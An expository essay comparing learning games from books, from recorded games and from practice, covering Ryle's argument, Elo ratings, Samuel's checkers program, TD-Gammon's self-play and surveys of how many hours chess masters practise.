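# Learning from Practice and Learning from Text: What Chess and Other Games Show About Reinforcement and Self-Play

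## Reading, copying and practising: three ways to learn a game

A person can learn a board game by reading about it, by copying the moves of stronger players, or by playing it. Psychologists and computer scientists have used chess, Go and similar games to find out how much each method contributes. These games suit the purpose because their rules are fixed, their results are clear, and chess federations rate players on a numerical scale. An experimenter can also withhold every book and recorded game from a computer program, which nobody can do with a person, and see how well it learns from play alone.

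Reading alone often doesn't make someone a strong player. In *Deep Learning and the Game of Go*, a manual for programmers by Pumperla and Ferguson, one of the two writers says he had read about a dozen Go books by strong professionals and knew one almost by heart, but was still an intermediate amateur. In the chapter *Learning by practice*, he attributes the gap between himself and professionals to practice. He roughly estimates that a player gets through perhaps five or ten thousand games before turning professional, and says the subtleties those games teach are lost when summarised in a book. This is a guess based on his own case, and professionals also differ from amateurs in other ways, such as the age at which they began.

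The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had already given a reason to expect such cases in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). He imagined a clever chess player who passes on to a poor one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The poor player memorises them all, can recite them on demand, and still plays badly. Ryle rejected the objection that this player does not really know the maxims, and would play well if he thought of the relevant one at the right moment. He argued that picking out the relevant maxim, and seeing how it applies, already takes intelligence, and that a further maxim about when to use the others would raise the same difficulty.

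An opening familiar to most beginners illustrates this. White moves the king's pawn two squares, Black does the same, and White brings the queen out to the side of the board (in chess notation, 1.e4 e5 2.Qh5). Suppose Black has learned to drive away an early queen with a pawn. Pushing the g-pawn one square does attack the queen, but the queen then takes Black's e-pawn, giving check and attacking the rook in the corner. Black has to deal with the check, so White wins the rook. The sound reply is to bring out the queen's knight, which defends the e-pawn. White then plays the bishop to c4, threatening checkmate on f7, and now the same push of the g-pawn, based on the same maxim, is a good move. Ryle's argument establishes that reciting a maxim and playing well are different abilities, but it leaves open how much reading helps a player get from one to the other.

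### What each source gives the learner

Instruction text is writing that states rules or advice, such as a rulebook, a manual, a textbook or the commentary on a game. It can give reasons, and one sentence can cover thousands of positions. A reader who learns that the knight comes out *because* the e-pawn needs defending may avoid losing a rook in many games. But the writer never sees the reader's moves and cannot correct a misunderstanding, and sometimes the text is wrong. Francis Beale's *The Royall Game of Chesse-Play* (1656) describes the attack above with both king's pawns advancing one square instead of two, probably by mistake. With Black's pawn on that square, White's bishop no longer reaches f7, so Black's king can capture the queen. A reader could memorise the line without noticing that it fails, but would find out within four moves by playing it against a competent opponent.

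Game records list the moves that others played, without explanation. Havanur (2026), reviewing the commercial collection MegaBase, counted about 11.9 million games, the earliest played in Valencia in 1475. The free chess server Lichess publishes every rated game played on its site, including more than 7 billion under standard rules. A learner can look up what others did in a position and do the same, but the records contain no reply to a move that nobody tried. They also include everyone's mistakes. In *Is Scholars Mate The Best Beginner Opening?*, the Chess.com instructor CoachJKane looked up the position after White's early queen move among players rated under 600 and found more than 63 million cases of Black pushing the g-pawn and losing the rook. A learner who copied those games would copy the blunder, which is why Pumperla and Ferguson, in the chapter *Learning from data*, warn that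 a network trained on examples is only as good as its data.

Practice means choosing one's own moves and learning from what follows. Its great advantage is that learners get feedback on their own moves, including ones no author foresaw. But it is slow and noisy. At the level CoachJKane examined, White won half of the games that began with the early queen move and Black won 45 per cent, so a single result teaches either player very little about any one decision.

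Practice also lets a machine learn without good examples to copy, as long as its attempts can be scored. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Relationship to Supervised Learning* (Barto and Dietterich, 2004) distinguishes tasks in which people can supply correct examples from tasks in which they can only score attempts, such as master-level chess. Few people can show a learner the best move in a hard position, but anyone who knows the rules can tell who won.

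In real study, reading, copying and practising overlap. The chess coach Solon, in *Why Chess Books Don't Work*, noticed that quickly improving players often spend little time on books, and compared the reader of many chess books to someone who finishes a stack of basketball manuals before stepping onto a court. Two replies defended books. Exeter Chess Club's *Why Chess Books Do and Don't Work* credited good books with a richer theory of learning than Solon allowed, and kbsmoove, in *Chess Books Work*, likened them to a calculus course, where students hear an explanation and then solve problems. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Solon recommended working on one book at a time, and granted that a workbook already includes practice. A reader who chooses a move before checking the printed answer is practising. None of these writers offered a controlled comparison, and fast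 improvers may differ from slow ones in more than their reading.

Game records are a form of text, but they record other people's practice. A player who studies master games benefits from a great deal of trial and error without having gone through it. Records can also supply material for new practice. Lichess built its chess puzzles by going through 600 million analysed games and checking the interesting positions with Stockfish, a strong chess program, which took more than 100 years of processor time. Solvers must find the move for themselves, and the site treats each attempt as a rated game between the solver and the puzzle.

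### The Elo rating

Comparing learners requires a measure of strength, and in chess that is usually the Elo rating, a number from which anyone can calculate the score to expect between two players. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. In the form that Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, set out for the American federation, the formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

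For equal players the exponent is 0, and the expected score is 1/2. For a player rated 200 points above the opponent, the exponent is −0.5. Ten to that power is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 gives 0.76, or 76 points from 100 games. With a gap of 400 points the exponent is −1, and 1/1.1 gives 0.91, or ten points from eleven games. The expected score differs from the chance of winning because a draw counts as half a point. A score of 76 could come from 76 wins and 24 losses, or from 52 wins and 48 draws.

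After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores. Under the rules of the international federation, FIDE (2023), the multiplier is 20 for an established adult player rated below 2400. Such a player rated 1800 gains about 15 points for beating someone rated 2000 and loses about 5 for losing to them. FIDE takes expected scores from a printed table based on a slightly different curve, which gives the stronger player 0.92 when the gap is 400 points.

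Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that, on FIDE's scale, players informally call someone a master from a rating of 2200, the grandmaster title requires 2500, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in May 2014.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so if a federation added 500 points to every player's rating, its predictions would stay the same. A rating therefore has meaning only within the group of players who produced it, and Lichess, in *Chess rating systems*, tells its users that they cannot compare ratings between sites. Glickman and Doan's conversion turns a FIDE rating of 1500 into about 1277 on the American scale, but a FIDE rating of 2200 into 2264, so adding a fixed number of points cannot convert one scale to the other. *The Universal Rating Converter* (2024) puts one group of weak players at about 550 on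 Chess.com, 1250 on Lichess and 350 with US Chess. A single scale can also change over time. US Chess (2024) reported that in March 2024 FIDE raised every rating below 2000 by two fifths of its distance from 2000, which turned a 1500 player into a 1700 player.

Lists that rate programs by their games against one another use another scale. Computer Chess Index (2026) runs some of its programs on Lichess to link the two scales, but warns that they are not directly comparable. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who has worked on chess programs for decades, wrote in a forum discussion, *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, that rating gaps measured between computers are larger than the gaps the same programs would show on the human scale. A claim that a program plays at "1800" is therefore incomplete unless it names the scale.

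### How a program learns a game

Programs can draw on the same sources as people, and researchers have names for the parts of a program. Suppose a program is playing Black in the position above, where White's queen is already out and it is Black's turn. The program's *policy* is the part that gives each possible move a probability. It might give 50 per cent to the knight move, 30 per cent to the push of the g-pawn, and the rest to other moves. Its *value* is an estimate of how likely a player is to win from a given position. A sensible value for Black would be near even after the knight move and far lower after the pawn push.

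*Search* means working through possible moves and replies before choosing. Starting from the pawn push, the program tries the queen's capture with check, then each Black reply, then the capture of the rook. Traditional chess programs count a pawn as 100 and a rook as about 500, Regan notes, so the line ends badly for Black. The program scores the pawn push on the assumption that White will choose whatever is worst for Black.

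The difficulty is the number of lines. A typical position offers 30 to 40 moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side means examining some 800,000 lines or more. Programs avoid much of this work by skipping replies that no longer matter. Once a program finds that the queen's capture refutes the pawn push, it doesn't need to examine White's other replies to the push. Even so, the search usually has to stop before the end of the game, and the program then relies on its value for the position it has reached.

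A program can acquire its policy by *imitation learning*, which trains it to reproduce the moves in game records. If the records came from players rated under 600, the pawn push would get a high probability, because such players often choose it. *Reinforcement learning* uses no model answers. It raises the probability of choices that led to better outcomes. The program pushes the pawn in some games and moves the knight in others, receives a number for the result at the end of each game, and adjusts its probabilities. Because the number comes long after the choice, good and bad moves from the same game share the credit or blame, and it takes many games to show that the pawn push does poorly. The program must also keep trying moves it currently rates low, or it would never discover that one of them is better.

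In *self-play* the program's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself. At first both sides may play more or less at random, and White rarely makes the capture that punishes the pawn push. When White begins to find it, the push starts losing and Black turns to the knight. White then finds the bishop move that threatens mate, and Black has to learn that pushing the g-pawn is now the right answer. The opponents improve along with the learner, which keeps the games instructive, although a mistake can survive if no copy punishes it. Training can also combine self-play with search. The program finds a good move slowly by searching, then adjusts its policy to propose that move at once. This is a form of *distillation*, in which one model learns to reproduce the outputs of a stronger model or of itself aided by search.

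A *language model* is a program trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, which can include chess manuals, chess forum arguments and game records in notation. Given the opening moves above as text, the model continues with whatever its training has made likely, which could be the knight move or the blunder. It is the closest machine equivalent of the reader with a dozen Go books, though it learns from far more text. Until someone trains it further, it has never played a game in which its own moves were answered.

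Evidence on how much practice a learner needs beyond reading comes from studies of both people and programs. The studies of people include surveys of how many hours chess players spend on the game and experiments on reading instructions before play. The studies of programs compare the same kind of system trained with and without games it has played itself.

Imitating the players in the records makes it hard to surpass them, because even the best human games contain errors. Self-play doesn't copy human games, so it avoids this difficulty. Programs such as AlphaZero, which started from the rules alone, tested whether self-play could produce a player stronger than any in the records. Researchers call a program *superhuman* when it is stronger than the best human players under stated match conditions, such as the time each side has and the computing power the program may use.

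## Checkers and backgammon programs that learned from books and from their own games, 1959 to 1995

Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, wrote a checkers program that learned first from its own games and later from those of masters. He chose checkers (draughts) over chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on learning. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes how the program searched a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. The score was a sum of features of the board, such as mobility and control of the centre, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel fixed one term himself, the advantage in pieces, because it defined the program's goal.

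### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel's simplest method, rote learning, did not change the program's scoring function. The program stored positions from its games with the scores that search had given them. If it looked three moves ahead and reached a stored position whose score came from another three-move search, the new score reflected six moves. The program could then store the position it had started from with that score, and later games could build on it.

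Samuel found that the program also needed what he called a sense of direction. With two kings against one, almost every move keeps the win, so a program that scores all winning positions alike can keep moving without finishing the game. He therefore reduced each score slightly for every move back through the search, so that a quick win scored higher than a slow one.

Samuel's rote-learning program played against itself and many people, including several masters, and followed many published games. By the end its tape held about 53,000 positions. It played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that a significantly better middle game would require at least twenty times as many stored positions.

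Samuel had the program revise its scoring function so that it would learn more from each game. He set up two players, Alpha, which changed its weights after every move, and Beta, which kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's scoring function. If Alpha lost three games, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a crude way to move it off a scoring function that had stopped improving.

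Samuel's program adjusted Alpha's weights using a number he called delta. After each move, it compared the score it had given Alpha's previous position with the score that search now gave the current one. If the earlier score was 4 and the new one 10, delta was 6. Samuel trusted the later score more because it came from a search further into the game, so a positive delta meant the earlier score had probably been too low. Features that had counted in Alpha's favour then needed more weight, and those that had counted against it needed less. The program kept a running correlation between each feature and delta and set the weights from these correlations. It used 16 of 38 features at a time and replaced those that correlated poorly.

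In a footnote, Samuel pointed out a loophole in this procedure. A scoring function that only counted the squares on the board would never produce a delta, but it would be useless. The piece-advantage term, which the program could not alter, closed the loophole.

In the first series of 28 games, Alpha played the first seven extremely badly. By the third group of seven, fairly good amateurs called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it seemed better than average. But its weights swung wildly, and at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point. One cause was that an opponent's blunder made Alpha's earlier position look better than it was. Samuel made the program respond less to positive deltas and changed several other details. In the next 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses in the first series, though a programming error had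 stopped Beta from updating during part of the second series. Samuel concluded that a program could learn to play better than its author in 8 to 10 hours of machine time.

The self-taught program's strengths were the opposite of the rote learner's. It played a good middle game but opened weakly, and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel reasoned that storing positions helps most when a move's result comes much later, while adjusting weights helps most when positions vary too much to recur.

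Samuel measured his program's progress by playing it against people and by comparing its choices with those of masters. The program went through a published game and rated every legal move in each position. If L is the number of moves it rated below the master's move and H the number it rated above, its agreement is (L − H)/(L + H). A program that always put the master's move on top would score 1, and one that rated as many moves above it as below would score 0. In 1959 Samuel used published games mainly to test the program, and he resisted giving it human knowledge of how to play.

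By the time of *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel was training his program with a ratio he had earlier used to test it. He had about 250,000 positions from master games, most of them draws, put on magnetic tape. For each feature, the program counted how many alternative moves scored lower than the master's move (L) and how many scored higher (H). The ratio, (L − H)/(L + H), became the feature's weight. This is imitation learning, and Samuel compared it to the way books speed up human learning.

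He found it much faster than learning from play, for three reasons. The program could process 300 to 600 moves a minute, compared with about one a minute in actual games. The positions came from strong play from the start, whereas a novice playing itself mostly reaches novice positions. The master's move gave a direct answer for each position, so the program no longer had to infer from delta which features deserved credit.

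Samuel also replaced the weighted sum, in which control of the back row is worth the same whatever else is on the board. Following a proposal by Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT, he used tables with a separate entry for each combination of features. Five features with three possible values each need 3⁵ = 243 entries. After about 174,000 book moves, the tables reached an agreement of 0.48 with the masters, which means that the program rated 74 per cent of the alternatives below the master's move. The weighted sum had stopped improving after about 50,000 moves, at an agreement of 0.26, or 63 per cent. The program therefore learned more from the same books once its scoring function could represent how features interact.

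These results show that the program learned faster from books, but measuring agreement with masters gives no credit for a move better than the master's, and Samuel also improved the program's search in the same years. The program remained weaker than strong human players. In 1965, using weights learned from about 150,000 book moves, it lost all four of its postal games with the world champion, W. F. Hellman, and drew one hurried game across the board.

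The program also depended on features that people had thought of. Ryle's imaginary expert could pass on every maxim he had, but Samuel had consulted some of the best players in the world and found them "quite unable to express their immense knowledge of the game in words".

### Neurogammon and TD-Gammon

This problem was more pressing in backgammon, because search helps less there. Two players race their checkers round a track in opposite directions, moving by the roll of two dice, and can send a lone enemy checker back to the start by landing on it. There are 21 possible rolls, with about 20 legal moves for each, so each move a program looks ahead multiplies the possibilities by several hundred. A program therefore needs good judgement of positions instead of deep search.

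In *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (1989), Tesauro and Sejnowski took that judgement from a human expert. They used a neural network, a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units and learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. They trained it on positions the expert had evaluated, and it reached an intermediate-to-advanced level. Gerald Tesauro then built Neurogammon, which learned from recorded expert games. Its input included the position of every checker and features he had designed to capture expert concepts. Neurogammon won the backgammon event at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad.

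TD-Gammon used the same kind of network but did not train on expert games. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how the network started from random weights and chose the moves for both sides. Early games sometimes lasted thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. Within a few thousand games the network had learned to hit exposed checkers and protect its own, and it learned subtler ideas after tens of thousands.

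A self-taught network with 40 units in its middle layer practiced for 200,000 games, receiving only the positions of the pieces. It played about as well as Neurogammon, which had both expert games and hand-built features. When Tesauro gave the self-taught network Neurogammon's features, it far surpassed Neurogammon. The features therefore helped a good deal, but self-play beat imitation when both programs had them. Part of self-play's advantage may have come from more practice, because a computer can produce as many games of its own as time allows, while a collection of expert games is limited.

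Versions with the added features then played some of the world's best players, including former world champions Bill Robertie and Paul Magriel. Backgammon players count points as well as wins, because some wins are worth double or triple.

| Version | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

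Robertie estimated that the best earlier commercial program would lose 0.66 points a game against such opponents. The program improved after version 1.0 partly because later versions looked two moves ahead and partly because they trained longer, for 1.5 million games in the case of version 2.1, according to the Wikipedia article *TD-Gammon*. Matches of this length can't separate players of nearly equal strength, because the results depend too much on the dice. In a longer series of 100 games in 1998, the program lost to the world champion by 8 points, according to the same article. In *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), Tesauro judged that with shallow search the program surpassed the best human players, and that at least two other programmers' networks appeared to do so as well.

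### Temporal-difference learning step by step

The "TD" in the program's name stands for temporal difference, a family of methods that the computer scientist Richard Sutton named. They train a program to predict the outcome by comparing each prediction with the next one. After each move, the network's weights change by this amount:

change = α × (Y(t+1) − Y(t)) × [g(t) + λ·g(t−1) + λ²·g(t−2) + …]

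Here Y(t) is the estimate for the position at time t, and Y(t+1) is the estimate one move later. The learning rate α is a small number that keeps each change modest. The gradient g(t) gives the direction to move the weights to raise the estimate Y(t). λ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y(t+1).

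Suppose, for example, that a program keeps a separate number for every position, so that each gradient is 1 for its own position and 0 for all others. A game passes through positions A, B and C, and White then loses. The program's initial estimates of White's chances of winning are 0.70 in A, 0.60 in B and 0.20 in C. Let α be 0.1 and λ be 0.5.

| Event | Error | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
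| Game reaches B | 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Game reaches C | 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| White loses | 0 − 0.20 = −0.20 | 0.665 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

When the game reaches C, the estimate for B falls by 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, and the estimate for A falls by half as much. Most of the correction to B therefore comes before the game ends. If λ were 1, each position's later errors would add up in full, and the estimate for A would fall by 0.07, a tenth of the gap between it and the final result. If λ were 0, the estimate for A would fall by only 0.01 in this game, but later games that passed from A to B would move it towards B's new, lower estimate.

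TD-Gammon's network uses the same weights for all positions instead of storing a separate number for each, so correcting its estimate for B also changes its estimates for similar positions. It gives four estimates instead of one, which are the chances of an ordinary win and a double win for each side.

Samuel's delta worked on much the same principle, moving earlier scores closer to later ones. TD-Gammon, however, compared its last estimate in each game with the actual result, so it did not need a fixed term like piece advantage to tie its estimates to winning. Its network could also represent interactions between features, which Samuel's weighted sum could not.

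### What experts learned from TD-Gammon

TD-Gammon changed how experts opened backgammon. For about thirty years, nearly all of them had played the 1 in the rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by "slotting", moving a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. The opponent may hit the checker there, but otherwise the player can quickly build a strong position. TD-Gammon rated it better to use the 1 to split the two rearmost checkers, moving one of them from the 24 point to the 23 point.

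In 1992 Robertie published an article that included TD-Gammon's rollouts of the two plays, splitting and slotting. In a rollout, a computer finishes the game thousands of times from each position with different dice and compares the average results. A few leading players tried splitting in tournaments and did well with it. Tesauro reports that by 1995 splitting had almost entirely replaced slotting in tournament play. The tournament results are more independent evidence than the rollouts, which used TD-Gammon's own play to test the move it preferred.

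Kit Woolsey, then one of the highest-rated players in the world, analysed dozens of the program's games. He thought it judged positions far better than he did, and that people kept an advantage only in technical situations where they could calculate. A program trained to imitate expert games would probably not have given up slotting, because nearly all the experts in those games slotted.

### Why it worked in backgammon

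Tesauro offered several explanations, most of which involve the dice. Random rolls push the learner into varied positions, even if it always plays the move it rates best. In a game without chance, self-play can stay within a narrow set of games where bad habits go uncorrected, a failure that Tesauro notes researchers had seen in checkers and Go. Dice also help ensure that even random play finishes a game, so the network eventually receives a result to learn from. In a game without chance, random players might repeat positions forever.

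Dice make the chance of winning smoother too, so a small change in a backgammon position usually changes it only slightly. In chess, perfect play from any position leads to a win, a loss or a draw, and moving one pawn can change which. Smoothness may also explain how TD-Gammon chose good moves with inaccurate estimates. Its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, but the positions it could reach with a given roll were similar, so the errors were similar and largely cancelled when it compared them.

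Simple rules also work better in backgammon than in chess or Go. Early in training, the network learned rules that hold in almost every position, such as that exposed checkers are bad, and these alone made it better than a typical human beginner. In chess and Go, the value of a piece depends more on the pieces around it, so Tesauro expected such rules to give much weaker play.

Sebastian Thrun had encouraging early results from a chess program that practised against an existing program, Gnuchess, instead of itself. Researchers working on Othello and Go found that they had to add randomness artificially, which gave some support to the idea that variety matters. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero later learned Go and chess by self-play, so dice were helpful but not necessary.

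Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested how much of TD-Gammon's success came from temporal-difference learning. They started with a similar network whose 3,980 weights were all zero. They made a slightly altered copy and had the two play pairs of games with the same dice. If the copy won clearly enough, they moved the network's weights 5 per cent of the way towards the copy's. After 100,000 rounds, the network won about 40 per cent of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on human expert preferences. Their best networks won about 45 per cent.

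Pollack and Blair concluded that the main causes of success were the game itself and the learner's steadily improving opponent. In games between copies of their network, each side usually kept between a 15 and an 85 per cent chance of winning for as long as the players could still hit each other's checkers. Almost every move could therefore affect the result, whereas in many other games an early blunder decides the result and the learner gains nothing from the later moves. They also tried training against fixed opponents. The network improved quickly at first against a weak opponent and then slowed, and it improved very slowly at first against a strong one. A version that played itself did better than those trained against fixed opponents, because its opponent was always about as good as it was.

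*Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (Tesauro, 1998) disputed Pollack and Blair's claim to have matched Tesauro's early self-taught networks. His network with the same number of middle-layer units as theirs won 55.7 per cent of 10,000 games against Pubeval. By his conversion, the gap between that and their 40 to 45 per cent is about 400 to 550 rating points, at least as much as the difference between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated their experiment, his best network won 41 per cent, and its weights stayed so small that it could only add up features, not combine them. This fits his working hypothesis that their method learned the simple rules but missed the interactions. Temporal-difference learning therefore made a large difference to how well the networks played, but Pollack and Blair had shown that in backgammon even random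 changes and a well-matched opponent could take a learner past the beginner's stage.

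## How many hours chess masters needed, and of what kind: surveys from 1973 to 2019

TD-Gammon played 1.5 million games in training, more than anyone could play in a lifetime. People become chess masters with far less experience, but most still need years. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tried to count the hours masters spent on chess and find out how they used them.

### What a master sees on the board

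Much of this research grew out of a memory test by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who found that masters could look at a position for five seconds and then rebuild it almost perfectly. He also found that masters consider no more moves than weaker players, but spend less of their time on bad ones.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to set it up on an empty board. The middle-game positions came from real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. On the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. Chase and Simon then scattered the pieces at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

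The master therefore didn't have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that he recognised familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and remembered each group as a single item. To find where one chunk ended and the next began, they timed players in a second task, in which the players copied a position and could look back at it as often as they liked. Players seldom paused for more than two seconds between pieces they placed after a single glance, so Chase and Simon treated any longer pause as the boundary between two chunks. Over three quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar kinds: chains of pawns, a castled king with its defenders, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

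Recognising the game made almost no difference to how accurately the master placed the pieces. He recognised four of nine positions taken from a puzzle book, and placed 83 per cent of the pieces correctly in those four and 79 per cent in the other five. His knowledge was more like Samuel's later tables, which scored combinations of features, than like the 53,000 whole positions that Samuel's rote learner stored on tape.

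Chase and Simon's master recalled larger chunks than the beginner, as they expected, but he also recalled more of them, about eight per middle-game position against the beginner's five. They had expected the numbers to be the same because everyone's short-term memory holds about the same number of items. They had also tested only one master. *Expert Chess Memory*, a later retest, confirmed the two-second boundary but found that masters used much larger chunks than Chase and Simon's master had. It added another kind of knowledge, large stored patterns called templates. Other experiments have shown that strong players keep a small advantage even with random positions.

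If a master's skill depends on a large stock of patterns, it should take a long time to build up. In a companion article, *Skill in Chess*, Simon and Chase estimated that a master had spent roughly 10,000 to 50,000 hours playing or studying, and a good club player 1,000 to 5,000. They also noted that nobody seemed to have become a grandmaster with less than about a decade of intense preparation. These were rough estimates, and later players have become grandmasters in less than ten years. *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess* (Gobet and Campitelli, 2007) cites Magnus Carlsen, who by his own account hardly played until he turned eight and was a grandmaster at thirteen.

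### How a written rule becomes a quick response

Chase and Simon thought that masters see at once what they used to work out by slow, conscious reasoning. In 1982 the psychologist John Anderson described such a change in detail, and his account applies directly to people who start from a book. He proposed that a learner first holds a rule as a fact. To use the rule, the learner has to recall it, match its words to the situation and work out what to do, which is slow and takes attention. With use, the learner comes to link the situation directly to the action and no longer needs to recall the words. Steps that regularly follow one another merge into one. Further practice strengthens the links that work and widens or narrows the conditions that trigger them.

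Suppose the player in the first section who meets the early queen attack has read that Black should defend the e-pawn with the queen's knight. In her first game, she notices the queen, remembers the advice, finds the pawn under attack and works out which knight can protect it. After thirty such games, the knight move comes to mind when she sees the queen on the side of the board. She has probably also learned, by being checkmated once or twice, when to push the g-pawn instead.

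In Anderson's theory, reading gives the learner a starting point, and only practice makes them fast. The theory also offers a reply to Ryle, who argued that a player would need a further maxim to know when to apply the ones he had memorised. Anderson's learner learns when to apply a rule, as well as what to do, by using it. But the learner still has to apply the rule slowly and correctly the first few times, and the theory doesn't specify how many repetitions a chess player needs.

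### Deliberate practice

Simon and Chase's estimate counted all hours at the board together, from hard endings to casual games. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, argued that earlier researchers had found only weak to moderate links between practice and performance because those researchers defined practice too loosely. They used the term deliberate practice for activities "specially designed to improve the current level of performance". The learner concentrates on a task suited to what she already knows, gets immediate feedback and tries again. Ideally a teacher diagnoses her errors and sets exercises for her to do alone between lessons.

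Ericsson and colleagues distinguished deliberate practice from play, which people do for enjoyment, and from work, in which they included competitions. A baseball batter may face 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, of which one or two test a particular weakness. In three hours with a practice pitcher, he can face several hundred. A chess player who plays rook endings badly may not reach one in a whole weekend tournament, but she can set up the same ending twenty times at home. Samuel's program had gained in a similar way by going through book moves at hundreds a minute instead of playing out games.

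Ericsson and colleagues then went much further, arguing that differences in practice largely account for differences in ability, even among the best. They assumed that the more deliberate practice people have done, the better they perform. Apart from physical traits such as height, they thought inherited traits mattered mainly by affecting motivation and general activity level. Their own evidence came from musicians. The best violinists at a Berlin academy had practised alone for about 10,000 hours on average by early adulthood, thousands more than the less accomplished ones.

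### Two surveys of chess players

Charness, Tuffiash and colleagues (2005), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in Chess Expertise*, tested the idea by asking two samples of tournament players, one of 229 and one of 180, to estimate how much time they had given to various chess activities over the years. They chose the second sample so that age and rating were unrelated, because older players have had more time to accumulate hours, which could have distorted the comparison.

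Charness and colleagues considered serious study alone the chess activity closest to deliberate practice, and it was the strongest predictor of rating in both samples. Grandmasters had spent about 5,000 hours on it in their first decade of serious play, or just under ten hours a week, nearly five times as much as intermediate players. Tournament play and formal lessons were also associated with higher ratings. Together, the activities accounted for about 40 per cent of the variance, or spread, in ratings. If they had accounted for all of it, a researcher could have predicted every rating exactly.

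Gobet and Campitelli surveyed 104 players in Buenos Aires, from weak amateurs to three grandmasters, and got a different answer. They left questionnaires in a chess club and handed them out at tournaments. For each year of their lives, players wrote down how many hours a week they had studied alone and how many they had studied or practised with others, including tournament games. Gobet and Campitelli multiplied the weekly hours by 52 and added up the years. They used old rating lists to find when each of 34 players had reached 2200, the level of a master.

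| Practice before reaching 2200 | Mean hours | Fewest | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4,325 | 728 | 16,120 |
| With others, including games | 6,727 | 1,612 | 14,196 |
| Total | 11,053 | 3,016 | 23,608 |

The mean total is close to the lower end of Simon and Chase's estimate, but the slowest player needed almost eight times as many hours as the fastest. Some players had put in more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters. Gobet and Campitelli concluded, contrary to the 1993 theory, that practice is necessary but not sufficient.

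When Gobet and Campitelli looked for the best predictors of a player's rating, they found practice with others and coaching. Their equation is:

rating = 946 + 243 × log₁₀(hours of practice with others) + 168 if the player has had a coach

The logarithm of 1,000 is 3, so for a player with 1,000 hours and no coach the equation gives 946 + 729 = 1675. The logarithm of 10,000 is 4, which adds another 243 points.

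| Hours with others | No coach | Coached |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1675 | 1843 |
| 10,000 | 1918 | 2086 |

Each doubling of the hours adds about 73 points to the predicted rating, whether a player goes from 1,000 to 2,000 hours or from 10,000 to 20,000. The equation accounted for 36 per cent of the variance in ratings, so even among players with the same hours and coaching, ratings typically differed from the prediction by roughly 175 points.

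By this equation, a coached player would need about 29,000 hours with others to reach 2200, but the 34 players who reached it needed 6,727 on average. The equation describes the typical player with a given number of hours, including those who practised for decades without becoming masters. The average covers only the players who succeeded, who were probably faster learners. For the same reason, 11,053 hours is a poor guide to what an ordinary beginner would need.

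The two surveys disagree less than they appear to about whether players improve more by studying alone or by practising with others. In Buenos Aires, rating had a correlation of .54 with practice with others and .42 with practice alone, and Gobet and Campitelli could not rule out that chance produced the difference. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two measures are unrelated.) People who study a lot alone also tend to play a lot, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Practice with others also includes more than games. Opponents often go over a tournament game together afterwards, and a weaker player can learn a good deal from a stronger one's comments.

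The coaching result is open to a similar objection. The 168-point gain may mean that coaches help, or that clubs and parents find coaches for children who already play well.

### What owning chess books shows

In *The Impact of Domain-Specific Experience on Chess Skill* (2019), Burgoyne, Nye and colleagues reanalysed Charness and colleagues' two samples. They kept the 377 players whose highest rating they knew and included the number of chess books each player owned, which the 2005 analysis had left out.

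| Measure | Correlation with highest rating | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of serious study | .58 | 34% |
| Chess books owned | .58 | 34% |
| Hours of tournament play | .43 | 18% |
| Age at starting serious play | −.39 | 15% |
| Years of private lessons | .38 | 14% |
| Years of group lessons | .30 | 9% |

The share of variance is the square of the correlation. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the measures overlap. Players who study more also tend to own more books and play in more tournaments.

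Book ownership correlated with rating as strongly as study did, and much more strongly than tournament play did. But Burgoyne and colleagues assumed that players used their books for study, and had no record of whether they did. They also counted the books that players owned at the time of the survey, which could be decades after their best years, so strong players may have acquired many of them after becoming strong. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that reading matters more than playing.

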